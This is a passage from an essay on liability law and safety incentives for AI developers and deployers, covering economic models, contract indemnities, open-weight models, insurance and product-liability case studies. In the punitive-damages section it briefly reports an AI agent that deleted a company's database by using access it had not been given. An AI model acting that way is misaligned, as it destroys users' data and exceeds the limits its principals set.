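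Suppose the developer and deployer have equal costs and share the revenue equally. Without any rule, the developer brings the product to 25 points on a safety scale and the deployer adds another 25. A regulator then requires the deployer's product to reach 49, which the firms already exceed. The developer now adds no safety of its own, because it knows the deployer will do all 49 points itself rather than give up the product. Safety falls from 50 to 49. A requirement of 38 would cut safety by almost a quarter, while one below 37.5 would have no effect.

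Without the rule, the deployer adds 25 points to whatever it receives, so any point the developer skips is missing from the finished product and reduces the revenue the two firms share. With the rule, the deployer has to reach a fixed total, so it replaces the missing points at its own expense. Laufer and colleagues prove that with costs of this kind, some weak rule for the deployer backfires however the firms divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share.

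In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard never lowers total safety, whichever firm it applies to. The agencies already aim for a fixed total because each unit of training costs them the same, so a standard below that total does not change it. A developer that does less on safety earns a lower fee, because the agencies negotiate the fee after they know how safe the model is. By contrast, in Laufer and colleagues' model the revenue shares are fixed before anyone invests, so the developer keeps its share even when the deployer does all the work.

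Tsoy's timing seems closer to how developers sell access, because deployers choose among finished models at prices that change often. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, for example, allow the company to change its prices with 30 days' notice. But the other model's rising costs are more realistic than constant ones for safety work that gets harder as it goes on.

A safety rule differs from liability, and in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer cautions that the model does not measure the effect of any existing law or show whether liability, audits or taxes would work best. In liability law, the closest match to the model's safety rule is a clear negligence standard that applies only to deployers. The developer can count on the deployer to meet such a standard, whereas strict liability sets no target for the deployer to meet.

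If rules require the developer to reach 50 points on safety and the deployer to bring the finished product to 100, the product becomes twice as safe and each firm's profit rises by a third. The firms would not achieve this by agreement alone, because the deployer moves last and would gain by doing less than it had promised.

### When customers cannot see the developer's care

In both of these models, deployers know how safe the developer has made its AI system, but De Chiara and colleagues assume that they do not. In their model, a professional such as a doctor can consult an AI system before choosing between a safe treatment and a risky one. The AI is sometimes reliable and otherwise hallucinates, giving advice no better than a coin toss. The developer can pay to make it more reliable, but the doctor sees only the price and the general state of the technology. The doctor can also pay to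 check the advice, which exposes some hallucinations.

If the doctor (the "operator") is liable for harm to patients, the doctor checks the advice exactly when checking is worthwhile and takes the right risks. But the developer invests nothing, because it cannot charge for an improvement that its customer cannot see.

If the developer is liable, it invests in making the AI more reliable because this reduces the damages it pays. But since the developer pays when the AI's advice causes harm, the doctor may stop checking that advice. A doctor who cares a great deal about their reputation may even refuse to use the AI, knowing they would have too little reason to check its advice.

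Whether it is better to hold the doctor or the developer liable depends on how reliable the AI already is. In one example, the risky treatment harms 30% of patients and a check catches 80% of hallucinations. A liable doctor checks the AI's advice if the AI is reliable between about 14% and 89% of the time. Holding the doctor liable is better until the AI is reliable about 65% of the time, after which holding the developer liable is better. Between 65% and 89%, the developer's extra investment is worth more than the checks that doctors stop making. Above 89%, nobody needs to check, so holding the doctor liable has no advantage.

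Better checking can also weaken the developer's incentive to invest in safety. If doctors catch 80% of hallucinations, a liable developer pays for only a fifth of the harm it would if they caught none, so it gains only a fifth as much from making its AI more reliable.

De Chiara and colleagues consider a compromise in which the developer is liable only if the doctor checked the advice. This gives doctors a strong reason to check, sometimes stronger than it should be, but a court has to be able to tell whether they did. If everyone could see the developer's investment, no compromise would be necessary, because making the doctor liable would lead both to take the right amount of care.

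The theoretical model leaves out that real deployers can partly judge an AI system's safety and that developers have repeat customers to lose. A developer whose chatbot often hallucinates will soon lose business. But a developer could neglect protection against rare disasters for years before any customer noticed, so the assumption that nobody can see the investment is close to true for those disasters.

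### What developers' contracts promise

An indemnity, which is a promise to cover customers' legal losses, gives a developer a reason to make its model safer even if customers cannot tell how safe it is and prices therefore cannot reward safety. In 2023, Microsoft promised to protect paying customers sued by copyright owners over material its AI generated. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can commit a developer to invest more in avoiding infringement. By the end of that year, Adobe, Google, IBM, OpenAI, Shutterstock and Anthropic had made similar promises, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*. Customers of free versions generally were not covered.

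Developers' standard terms do not extend these promises to other harms. Anthropic indemnifies its commercial customers only against claims over intellectual property. For everything else, it provides its services "as is" and limits its liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. It excludes compensation for lost profits and lost data, and applies these limits to negligence and strict product liability as far as the law allows. Customers have to decide where a person should review the output.

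Suppose a deployer pays $2 million a year for a model, and a flaw in the model leads to a $1 billion judgment against the deployer. Under terms like these, the deployer could recover at most 0.2% of the judgment from the developer.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, also indemnify customers for the model's output only against intellectual property claims. Customers lose this protection if they disabled or ignored OpenAI's filters or safety features. This exclusion is much like the compromise for doctors, since the developer pays only if the customer has taken some care. The terms make users responsible for what agents do on their behalf and for overseeing those agents appropriately.

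A May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement required a customer to cover OpenAI's losses if a third party sued OpenAI over an application the customer had built on its models. A newer version, which took effect in January 2026, still limits what a customer can recover to 12 months of payments, according to a machine-written summary in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*.

The best available survey suggests that such terms are common. Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* uses data from TermScout, a company that rates contracts, to compare a sample of AI vendors' contracts with those for other online software.

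| Share of contracts in which the vendor | AI vendors | Other online software |
|---|---|---|
| Caps its own liability | 88% | 81% |
| Caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Warrants that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Promises to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |

Only a third of the AI vendors indemnified customers against intellectual property claims, so the developers' promises on this point are more generous than usual. Mack does not say how many contracts the sample contained, and many AI vendors are deployers that build on someone else's model. Liability caps are nearly as common in ordinary software contracts, and AI vendors differ more in promising less about their products.

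Larger customers can negotiate, and IAPP's *Contracting around AI* says they can choose more expensive business plans with higher liability caps. According to advice in the National Law Review, a vendor may refuse to cover biased or inaccurate output, but customers can use that refusal to negotiate for bias detection or human review. Such terms might improve safety more directly than an indemnity would.

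Developers have sensible reasons to cover copyright claims but not, say, deleted databases. The developer chose the training data, and a deployer can do little about it. But a deployer fully covered for deleted data would have less reason to require confirmations or tell its users to keep backups. That is a reason to cover only part of the loss, or only customers that take specified precautions, but it does not justify a cap of one year's fees when the loss could be hundreds of times larger.

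An indemnity is also worth only as much as the firm that gave it can pay. *AI insurance gap*, by the US law firm Honigman, reports that insurers increasingly limited or excluded cover for AI losses in 2025 and 2026.

These terms mostly leave liability with the deployer or move it there. If deployers could judge a model's safety, this would do little to weaken the developer's incentive to invest in safety, because deployers would pay less for a riskier model. If they cannot, the terms remove much of that incentive. The liability caps do not stop third parties from suing the developer directly, because third parties have not agreed to them. But if the deployer has promised to cover the developer's losses, even a successful lawsuit costs the developer little as long as the deployer can pay. Some bills would therefore override such clauses.

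### Open-weight models

Prices and contracts pass the least liability back to the developer when it publishes its model's weights, as the Chinese company Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3 in 2026. A business that runs such a model on its own servers typically pays the developer nothing, and their only agreement may be a standard licence that disclaims liability. The developer cannot charge these businesses more for a safer model, and it may not know who they are. They can test the model more thoroughly than one they reach over the internet, but because the model is free, their findings do not affect its price.

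In another appendix, Tsoy considers agencies that switch to an open-weight model whose developer has done no extra safety training. Agencies that were already adding their own safety training to a paid model reach the same level of safety as before, but each now repeats work that one developer could have done for all. If the paid model's developer had been doing all the safety training, safety falls.

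Open-weight models also strengthen the bargaining position of agencies that stay with the paid model. Tsoy finds that this lowers the developer's fee but not its safety investment, because the threat to leave reduces the fee by the same amount however safe the model is. But a developer would leave the market if its fees no longer covered its costs.

Some companies that publish a model's weights also sell access to the model, so safety work done for paying customers also benefits everyone who downloads it. But those customers have no use for some of the most important precautions. For example, a bank that uses a model on the developer's servers gains nothing from safeguards that still work after strangers fine-tune the weights, so it will not pay for them.

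The law can also move responsibility down the chain. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act treats a firm that substantially modifies a high-risk system as the system's provider. A business that fine-tunes an open-weight model may therefore take on the provider's duties, and because it pays the developer no fee, it cannot negotiate a discount in return.

For open-weight models, it therefore matters a great deal whom the law holds liable. If the deployer is liable, the developer bears none of the cost. A developer that is itself liable cannot recover the cost from the businesses that download its model, so it has to take more care, accept the risk, start charging for access, or keep the weights private.

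## When the party at fault cannot pay

Suppose the law is clear, and a developer with only $250 million knows that it will owe the whole loss if its model causes a $1 billion accident. It would lose $250 million whether the court ordered it to pay $1 billion or $10 billion, so it plans as if it bore a quarter of the $1 billion loss. In the invented example, it spends $4 million on care instead of $9 million.

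Economists call a firm judgment-proof when it cannot pay for all the harm it causes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that such firms take too little care and also pursue dangerous projects they should avoid. It gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The developer here expects to spend $4 million on care and lose $5 million in damages, so it would release any model worth more than $9 million, even though the care and the expected harm total $24 million.

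### How a lack of money differs from unclear law

A rich developer with a one-in-four chance of having to pay would also spend 4. Anyone who saw only the spending could easily blame the law when the cause was a shortage of money.

The two problems have different effects when accidents are smaller. If an accident would cost only $100 million, the developer with $250 million can pay in full and takes full care, while the rich developer still expects to pay only a quarter. A firm short of money may therefore work hard to prevent everyday mistakes but neglect rare disasters. The remedies differ too. Under strict liability, quadrupling damages would correct the rich developer's incentive but would not change the incentive of a firm that already stands to lose everything. Both problems can affect the same firm. A developer with $250 million and a one-in-four chance of paying spends only 1.5.

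Shavell found that when injurers are short of money, negligence gives them a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does, because a firm that meets the standard of care owes nothing. This advantage depends on the firm knowing the standard. The table assumes, as before, that a careless developer owes damages for all the harm its flaws cause.

| Developer's assets | Care under strict liability ($m) | Care if the standard is known to be 9 ($m) | Care if the standard could be anywhere from 0 to 18 ($m) |
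|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 9 | 9 | 9.3 |
| $500 million | 6.1 | 9 | 6.3 |
| $300 million | 4.5 | 9 | 4.6 |
| $100 million | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

A vague standard does not reduce the care taken by a developer that can pay the full $1 billion, and it makes no difference to one with $100 million, which ignores the standard anyway. But a developer with $300 million meets a clear standard and spends only about half as much under a vague one. For firms of this size, unclear law and a lack of money reduce care much more together than either would alone.

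### Making the developer cover the deployer's shortfall

The developer is often much richer than the start-ups that build on its model, so the law could make the developer pay the damages that the start-ups cannot. Hay and Spier (2005), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, studied this arrangement for products such as guns, cars and lawnmowers, whose users can injure other people. In their model, manufacturers compete for users who can see exactly how safe each product is, and both manufacturers and users can take precautions.

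Making users alone liable works perfectly if they can pay for all the harm they cause. In that case, they also buy the product only when its value exceeds its full cost, including the harm to strangers.

Users who cannot pay in full for the harm they cause take less care, choose cheaper and more dangerous products, and buy too many of them. Hay and Spier prove that the best strict liability rule in this case is residual liability, under which the user pays as much as it can and the manufacturer pays the rest. The user still takes too little care. But the user and the manufacturer together now bear the whole loss, so the manufacturer makes the product as safe as it should be and adds its share of the expected harm to the price. Users then bear the full cost to society through the price, their own liability and their spending on care, so they no longer buy too much.

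In the invented example, the rule helps most where Hay and Spier's assumption about visible safety fails. Suppose the deployer has $250 million and the developer has plenty of money.

| Who pays | Can the deployer see the developer's care? | Developer's care ($m) | Deployer's care ($m) | Total cost ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer only | Yes | 4 | 1.5 | 35.5 |
| Deployer, then developer for the shortfall | Yes | 9 | 1.5 | 30.5 |
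| Deployer only | No | 0 | 1.5 | 111.5 |
| Deployer, then developer for the shortfall | No | 7.7 | 1.5 | 30.7 |

A developer whose care cannot be observed has no reason to spend anything on safety if it owes none of the loss, but it spends most of what it should if it owes three quarters.

Residual liability can make society worse off when some users are more dangerous than others and the manufacturer can't tell them apart. In Hay and Spier's example, a product costs $10 to make. Of its users, 99% are harmless and value it at $12.99 each. The other 1% each cause $300 of harm, cannot pay for any of it, and value the product at $310.01. If only users are liable, the price is $10 and everybody buys. That is the best outcome, because even the dangerous users value the product at a penny more than the $310 it costs society. Under residual liability, the manufacturer has to add the average harm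 of $3 to its price. At $13, only the dangerous users still buy, so the price rises to $310 and nearly all the product's net value to society is lost.

This happens because the dangerous users are less sensitive to price than the harmless ones. When the dangerous users are more sensitive, a higher price mostly drives them out, and residual liability works better than making only users liable. With AI, either rule could work better. A fraud gang that profits well from a model would accept a price that sends hobbyists elsewhere. But a developer that runs the model on its own servers can check who its customers are and cut off suspicious ones, which the manufacturer in the example can't do. A developer that has published its model's weights is much more like that manufacturer.

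Differences in users' wealth cause another problem. The manufacturer has to cover the harm done by poor users but not by rich ones, so it would like to charge poor users more. But it can't tell who is poor, and poor users have reason to pose as rich. In Hay and Spier's model, manufacturers respond by selling rich users a product so expensive and so safe that poor users don't want it. Rich users therefore end up with more safety than is worthwhile. If enough users are rich, society would be better off without manufacturer liability. Developers of general-purpose models are probably far from that point, since so many deployers are small. Too much safety is also less worrying than too little when strangers bear the harm.

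Hay and Spier leave open how far up the supply chain the duty to cover a shortfall should go. They mention the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, for which Timothy McVeigh used fertiliser, diesel fuel and a rented truck, and ask whether the suppliers of all three should pay for the 168 deaths. Chip makers and cloud companies might ask the same question about harm caused by AI.

### Texas oil wells

Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied what happens when firms can no longer escape liability through bankruptcy. In June 2001, Texas passed a law requiring every oil and gas producer to have a bond or similar cover for environmental damage. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), insurers based premiums on a driller's finances and safety record, so small drillers with bad records paid the most.

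Each firm became subject to the requirement when it renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned the renewal months and firms could not change them, so Boomhower could compare firms already subject to the requirement with similar firms that were not yet.

About 16% of producers left the industry that year, roughly 5 percentage points more than Boomhower estimates would have left otherwise. Among the smallest fifth of firms, 28% left, compared with 7% of the largest fifth, whose exit rate was the same as the year before. Output at the smallest four fifths of firms fell by about 5%, and many of their leases passed to larger firms.

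The environmental improvements were much bigger than the fall in output. The number of unsealed wells abandoned by firms leaving the industry fell from about 16 a month to about 3. Violations of water-protection rules fell by roughly a quarter overall, with no clear change among large drillers, who had always had enough money at stake. Blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes from a well uncontrollably, became 69% less frequent for each active drilling rig. The blowout figure is the least certain, because blowouts are rare and Boomhower could count them only for the state as a whole. The estimated drop is 51% when neighbouring Louisiana is used as a comparison.

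Some of the improvement came from drillers taking more care, and some came from the worst drillers leaving and safer firms taking over much of their production. Only the improvement from greater care would carry over easily to frontier AI, because if one of the few leading developers left the market, it is unclear whether a more careful one would replace it.

Firms can also escape a liability by selling the asset that carries it. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, find that US wells earning little revenue are especially likely to be transferred, and to go to firms that earn less. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* reports that the new owners produce similar amounts from these wells but are less likely to seal them afterwards, a job that typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000 per well.

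### Factories whose parent companies no longer had to pay

A company can get much the same protection without selling anything by putting the dangerous work in a subsidiary. If the subsidiary goes bankrupt, the parent usually owes nothing more. Courts in parts of the country made an exception under the main US law on cleaning up toxic sites, and made parents pay if they controlled a subsidiary or merely had the ability to. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected those tests and held that a parent is liable as an operator only if it directly ran the polluting plant.

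Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used the ruling as a natural experiment. They compared plants in regions where parents gained protection with plants in regions where courts had already taken the narrower view. Their sample covers nearly 7,000 parent companies. They also compared plants with the same parent and plants that used the same chemicals, so a slump at one company or a new use for one chemical should not distort the results.

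Over the next five years, the newly protected plants put 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground. They made 15% to 17% fewer changes to their production processes to prevent pollution, such as modifying equipment, while their output did not rise. Their use of cheaper measures, such as better record-keeping, did not change. Akey and Appel found the effects mainly in subsidiaries closest to insolvency, where a parent's liability matters. Investors seem to have understood that the case could limit parents' liability, because shares in the most exposed parents rose by about 1% around the time of the Court's hearing.

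This is unusually direct evidence about safety investment because it covers precautions as well as pollution. It also separates the clarity of liability from its amount. *Bestfoods* made the law clearer by replacing conflicting regional tests with a single rule, but firms spent less on prevention because that rule let them pay less.

The effect was real but modest. Managers who had been facing cleanup bills averaging $43 million per site continued to prevent pollution after the parent company was no longer liable for those bills. They were still subject to other rules and had reputations to protect.

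### What frontier developers could pay

Trout asked whether AI developers could survive an unexpected $20 billion liability, which is about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Using figures from mid-2025, Trout concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon certainly could, because each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. Anthropic and OpenAI were in between, because most of their value was in software, know-how and staff who could leave, but their investors might have put in more money rather than let them fail.

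Trout expected a lack of assets to be the industry's main problem and was surprised that it was not. Trout now puts more weight on the race for market share and the founders' overconfidence, and asks whether Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of a major accident. They probably wouldn't, but this is only an intuition about two unusual people, and the many managers below them may respond to money much as the factory managers did.

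The bigger difficulty is that $20 billion may be too little. Trout chose that figure because insurers could cover it, but a pandemic that began with a model's help could cost far more. No developer could pay for a large enough disaster. A company worth $250 billion that faces a $1 trillion loss is as judgment-proof as the developer with $250 million that faces a $1 billion loss, because each can pay only a quarter of the loss.

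A developer's owners also have more to lose than its cash and equipment. Bankruptcy would cost them all the future profits they expect, which for a fast-growing AI company may be worth many times its current assets. Even a start-up with little cash therefore has a strong reason to avoid a ruinous accident. These expected profits are less help to victims, because investors would probably value an AI company much less after an AI disaster, just when it needed to raise money to compensate victims.

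### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil points out in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that no court can make a developer pay for a catastrophe that bankrupts it or leaves nobody to sue. Weil thinks most of the expected harm from advanced AI lies in such catastrophes, and proposes charging developers for them in advance, through punitive damages when a similar failure does limited harm.

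As a hypothetical example, suppose a model has a 10% chance of causing a $50 million accident and a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. Its expected harm is $5 million from the accident and $100 million from the catastrophe. A developer worth $20 billion can lose no more than that in the catastrophe, so it counts an expected loss of only $2 million and ignores the other $98 million. If a court adds $980 million in punitive damages whenever the smaller accident happens, the developer expects to pay another $98 million. Its total expected cost is then $105 million, equal to the expected harm.

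Current law would rarely allow this. US courts reserve punitive damages for especially bad conduct, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The award in the example is almost twenty times the compensation. Weil therefore wants legislators to change the law, and says in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that most objections come from people who doubt either that AI poses a catastrophic risk or that the change is politically feasible.

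A reply to that post raises a harder problem, which Weil accepts. Punitive damages give developers a strong reason to prevent the small accidents, which serve as warnings, without necessarily making the catastrophe less likely. In the example, a patch that stopped only the small accident would save the developer $103 million and society $5 million. The developer would therefore be willing to pay $50 million for the patch, even though it would also remove a warning.

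Weil would therefore allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways to prevent the small harm would also reduce the catastrophic risk. In the case of the agent that deleted PocketOS's database, there should be no punitive damages if the cheapest precaution was a confirmation step in Cursor, because that step would not stop a model from helping someone design a pathogen. The case for punitive damages is much stronger if the cheapest precaution was training the model not to use access it had not been given. The distinction is sensible, but a jury would have to settle a question on which AI researchers might disagree.

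The size of the award would be just as hard to settle. If one expert puts the probability of the catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in 100,000, their punitive damages figures would differ by a factor of ten. A developer could hardly predict such an award and would also have a strong reason not to disclose near misses. Van der Merwe and colleagues give tort law the smaller role of filling gaps until regulation arrives. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*.

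The scheme also works only if developers can pay $980 million. Perhaps for this reason, the framework Weil presented in February 2026 combines strict liability and punitive damages with insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities (Harvard College, 2026).

### When insurance makes firms more careful

The developer with $250 million would not choose to buy $1 billion of insurance, because three quarters of the premium would cover losses that it would otherwise escape through bankruptcy. Without insurance, its care and expected damages come to $9 million, while full insurance would raise its costs to at least $19 million. Proposals to use insurance as a safety measure therefore usually make it compulsory.

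If the developer is fully insured, its care depends on how much of that care the insurer can observe. An insurer that observes care perfectly will charge a premium equal to the expected harm. Each precaution then lowers the premium by its full benefit, and the developer spends $9 million on care. If the insurer observes nothing, the premium is the same whatever the developer does, so the developer spends nothing and the total cost is $100 million, compared with $24 million without insurance.

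A large deductible limits how much insurance weakens the developer's incentive to take care. If the developer has to pay the first $250 million of any loss itself, it spends about 4 on care even when the insurer can't observe that care, much as it would without insurance, and the victims still receive nearly all of their $1 billion loss. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, considers the alternative of letting only firms with enough assets operate. When insurers can't observe care, this can work better than insurance because firms keep their own money at risk. But it also shuts out small firms whose work would have been worth the risk.

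Insurers find it easier to verify equipment than behaviour. In his earlier paper, Shavell contrasts safety devices, which an insurer can check cheaply, with how well a nuclear utility trains its operators. For AI, an insurer could confirm fairly easily that an agent must ask before deleting data, or that a developer monitors its models. It would find it much harder to judge whether months of safety training had changed what a model does in rare situations.

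Insurers' record is mixed. Trout gives examples of insurers that audited their customers, enforced safety codes and paid for research. Car insurers, for instance, jointly fund an institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in crashes. But other insurers underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged firms to comply superficially and hide information that might help someone sue them.

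### What insurers cover

Most insurance for AI harm comes from policies written for other risks. In December 2025, Trout reported that a developer's professional errors policy might cover faulty advice or code, its general business insurance might cover injuries, and a cyber policy might occasionally cover security failures. Very few policies mentioned AI, though this had begun to change. Brokers expected existing policies to pay for most harms seen so far, such as false statements by chatbots and copyright violations. Courts tend to side with the customer when a policy is ambiguous.

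This accidental cover does little for safety. An insurer that covers AI only because it forgot to exclude it from the policy is unlikely to charge less for a safer model or ask how the developer tested it.

Honigman reports that insurers have been excluding AI from their policies. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, prepared exclusions for generative AI in general business insurance. The effect on safety depends on who loses cover. A rich developer that has to pay for its own accidents has more reason to prevent them. A small deployer without cover cannot pay the damages it owes, so its victims go uncompensated unless the law lets them collect from the developer.

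New policies written for AI could do better, because the insurer has to decide what it is covering and can ask for safeguards first. Trout, whose employer sells AI insurance, thinks this could make developers safer, but doubts that the market will produce cover for catastrophes without government intervention. Insurers can learn what works from the many claims that small accidents produce, but they have no past claims to learn from for catastrophes.

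Insurance is also inadequate for catastrophes. Policies almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also limit what the insurer will pay for any one mistake, so a developer with a $5 million limit gets at most $5 million for a flaw that leads to 50 lawsuits. The largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear plants, cover a few billion dollars, and a company that combines several policies can get no more than about $20 billion. US property and liability insurers together hold about $1.1 trillion in reserve beyond their expected claims, so a single trillion-dollar disaster would use up nearly all of it.

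## What product liability did to safety and innovation

Makers of cars, aircraft and medical devices have faced product liability suits for decades, but the evidence on whether firms that expect to pay for accidents spend more on preventing them is patchy. Outsiders rarely see a firm's safety budget, so most studies count accidents or inventions instead. Nearly all the studies examine changes in how much firms had to pay, and very few isolate the effect of how well firms could predict the amount.

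### Research spending across US industries

*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared large US manufacturers in the early 1980s to see whether those with higher expected liability costs also spent more on research. It used each firm's spending on liability insurance as a measure of those expected costs.

At the sample average, liability costs raised research spending relative to sales by 15%, so a firm that would otherwise have spent 2% of its sales on research spent 2.3%. When liability costs were very high, however, further increases went with less innovation. A firm that fears lawsuits can redesign a product, which takes research, or drop it, which makes the research pointless. Firms seem to favor redesigning products when liability costs are moderate and dropping them when costs are very high. The link was also stronger for research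 on products than for research on manufacturing processes, as one would expect if firms were redesigning what they sold.

The study's weakness is that it compares different firms instead of following the same firms through a change in the law. Firms that do a lot of research sell newer products, and insurers may charge more to cover a product with no track record. In that case, research would be raising liability costs, rather than liability costs affecting research. Much research is also unrelated to safety. The study mainly tests the effect of the level of liability, but its results probably also reflect some uncertainty, because insurers may charge more when claims are hard to predict.

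### The suppliers who stopped selling to implant makers

In the 1980s, a US company called Vitek made the leading artificial jaw joint. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 1983 and surgeons liked it, but after some years the implants began to break up and damage the bone around them. Vitek went bankrupt in June 1990, facing many lawsuits, and its patients sued the chemicals group DuPont, which could pay. DuPont had supplied about five cents' worth of a polymer for each implant.

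According to *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019), patients and their spouses then filed 651 lawsuits against DuPont. The company won every case that went to trial, but this took ten years and cost it more than $40 million. Its total revenue from the jaw implants had been a few thousand dollars. Around the same time, people with silicone breast implants were suing the suppliers of the silicone, including Dow Chemical and General Electric.

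The rule on component parts, which came up in the claim against Google over Character.AI, already favoured suppliers whose materials were sound. DuPont also routinely told implant makers that it had not made its materials for medical use. Even so, DuPont could not count on ending a case quickly or cheaply. In January 1993 it wrote to customers about the "unpredictable and excessive costs" of dealing with implant makers, and said it would phase out sales for permanent implants within about a year. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning had already stopped such sales. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits.

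If DuPont's revenue from the jaw implants was $5,000, all of it profit, a 1-in-8,000 chance of a $40 million legal bill would cancel it out. Polymer sales for implants were worth only about 0.005% of what suppliers earned from other industries, so leaving the implant market cost them almost nothing.

A supplier could try to charge more instead, but in Galasso and Luo's model this fails when expected liability is high enough. Suppose implant makers value a unit of material at anything from nothing to $100, spread evenly, and the material costs nothing to produce. Without liability, the supplier charges $50 and half of the implant makers buy. If each unit brings $40 of expected liability, the supplier charges $70 and 30% buy. Once expected liability reaches $100 a unit, the supplier can't charge enough to cover it and leaves the market. Expected liability in the model can include legal fees,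 managers' time and a dislike of unpredictable losses, as well as damages. If wealth attracts lawsuits, a supplier's other business also raises its expected liability, so DuPont's earnings from textiles and car parts would have made it a more attractive target.

Contracts could in theory have moved the risk back to the implant makers, and many of the suppliers that stayed did demand indemnities and proof of insurance. For the suppliers that left, negotiating with many small customers probably cost more than the sales were worth, and after Vitek it was hard to agree on how risky an implant was. An indemnity from a company like Vitek would also have been worth very little.

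To measure the effect on innovation, Galasso and Luo sorted about 46,600 US medical-device patents, with application dates from 1985 to 1995, into implant technologies and others. They excluded jaw and breast implants, which had failed. After 1990, implant patenting was 36% lower than if it had kept pace with patenting for other devices. The two groups had followed similar trends before 1990, and the gap widened over the following years as more suppliers withdrew. Applications to the FDA for high-risk implants fell by about half relative to similar devices. The suppliers' own inventing did not decline, since patenting on the affected polymers did not fall, even at DuPont. Galasso and Luo kept both conclusions in their 2022 published version.

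Foreign firms provide the best evidence against other explanations for the implant makers' cutbacks, such as nervous patients or fear of being sued themselves. These firms sold into the same US market but could more easily buy from suppliers outside the country. Implant patents fell by about 0.45 a year per category at US firms and by about 0.11 at foreign firms. The drop was more than four times as large at US firms, which held only about two and a half times as many patents to begin with. The number of implant operations also did not fall relative to other operations.

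In 1998, Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act. The Act lets a supplier ask a court for early dismissal from a case, provided that the supplier did not take part in designing, testing or producing the implant and that its material was not itself defective. Suppliers invoked the Act five times in its first 18 years and won each time. Implant patenting recovered over the four or five years after the Act passed. Galasso and Luo treat this recovery as only suggestive evidence of the Act's effect, because implant makers had also been finding new suppliers and offering stronger indemnities.

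The study does not cleanly separate the effect of the level of liability from the effect of its clarity, and Galasso and Luo say both risk and uncertainty rose after Vitek's bankruptcy. Still, it comes closer to testing clarity than most studies do. DuPont owed no damages in any case that went to trial, so suppliers left in large part because of the cost of finding out what they owed. The 1998 Act largely confirmed protection that suppliers already had in principle and made it quicker to use.

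It is much harder to say whether patients were better or worse off. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices were worth at least $4.1 billion a year, but they do not fully account for the injuries avoided, and some of the implants that nobody developed might have failed as Vitek's did.

### Whether an AI developer would leave too

Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where the same thing could happen. The conditions are a large supplier of a general-purpose input, many small customers that would go bankrupt if sued, and harm that is hard to predict. A developer that sells model access to start-ups meets all three conditions.

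But a frontier developer would give up much more of its business than DuPont did by leaving the market, since selling access to models is most of what a company like Anthropic does. If a developer makes $1 billion a year from agents, even a one-in-two chance each year of a $1 billion judgment would not make it stop selling them, though it would be a strong reason to make them safer. A developer can also do a lot to reduce the danger. DuPont sold a standard material that worked well in other products, and it had neither designed nor tested the jaw implant, so refusing to sell was almost the only precaution it could take. The implant study is therefore good evidence about when suppliers leave, but weak evidence about how much a supplier that stays will spend on safety.

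A developer could still leave part of its market, for example by forbidding medical uses or turning away small customers with no insurance. The customers it refused would be in much the same position as the implant makers. The comparison fits best for open-weight models, because the developer earns so little directly from businesses that download them that even a tiny chance of a large bill outweighs it, though it may have other reasons to publish, such as attracting paying customers. Leaving would not always be bad, because society is better off without a use so dangerous that no price would cover the harm.

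Lawmakers would need to be careful in modelling an AI law on the 1998 Act. Shielding polymer suppliers probably reduced safety very little, because they could do little to make an implant safer. AI developers control how a model behaves, so the same shield would remove liability from the firms most able to prevent harm. And since the Act protects only suppliers that stay out of design and testing, an AI version might discourage developers from helping their customers build safe products.

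### Old aircraft and more careful pilots

In 1994, the General Aviation Revitalization Act ended manufacturers' liability for accidents in small aircraft more than 18 years old. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, Helland and Tabarrok (2012) used that age limit to study how owners and pilots behaved once the manufacturer no longer had to pay. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when somebody else bears the loss.

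Ending aircraft manufacturers' liability made owners and pilots more careful and reduced the probability of an accident by about 13.6%, according to Tabarrok's summary, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013). Modest changes in how much and how people flew explain most of the drop. Owners retired older planes, and pilots made fewer night flights. They also took more precautions, such as filing flight plans and wearing seat belts. Owners and bereaved families could no longer expect a payment from the manufacturer, though it is a little surprising that money influenced people who were already risking their own lives.

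This is an unusually clean test of the level of liability because the Act reduced liability for a known group of planes to zero. It is also clean because the manufacturers had built these planes decades earlier and no longer controlled them, so any change in safety had to come from the people who owned and flew them. For the same reason, it cannot show whether liability makes manufacturers design safer planes.

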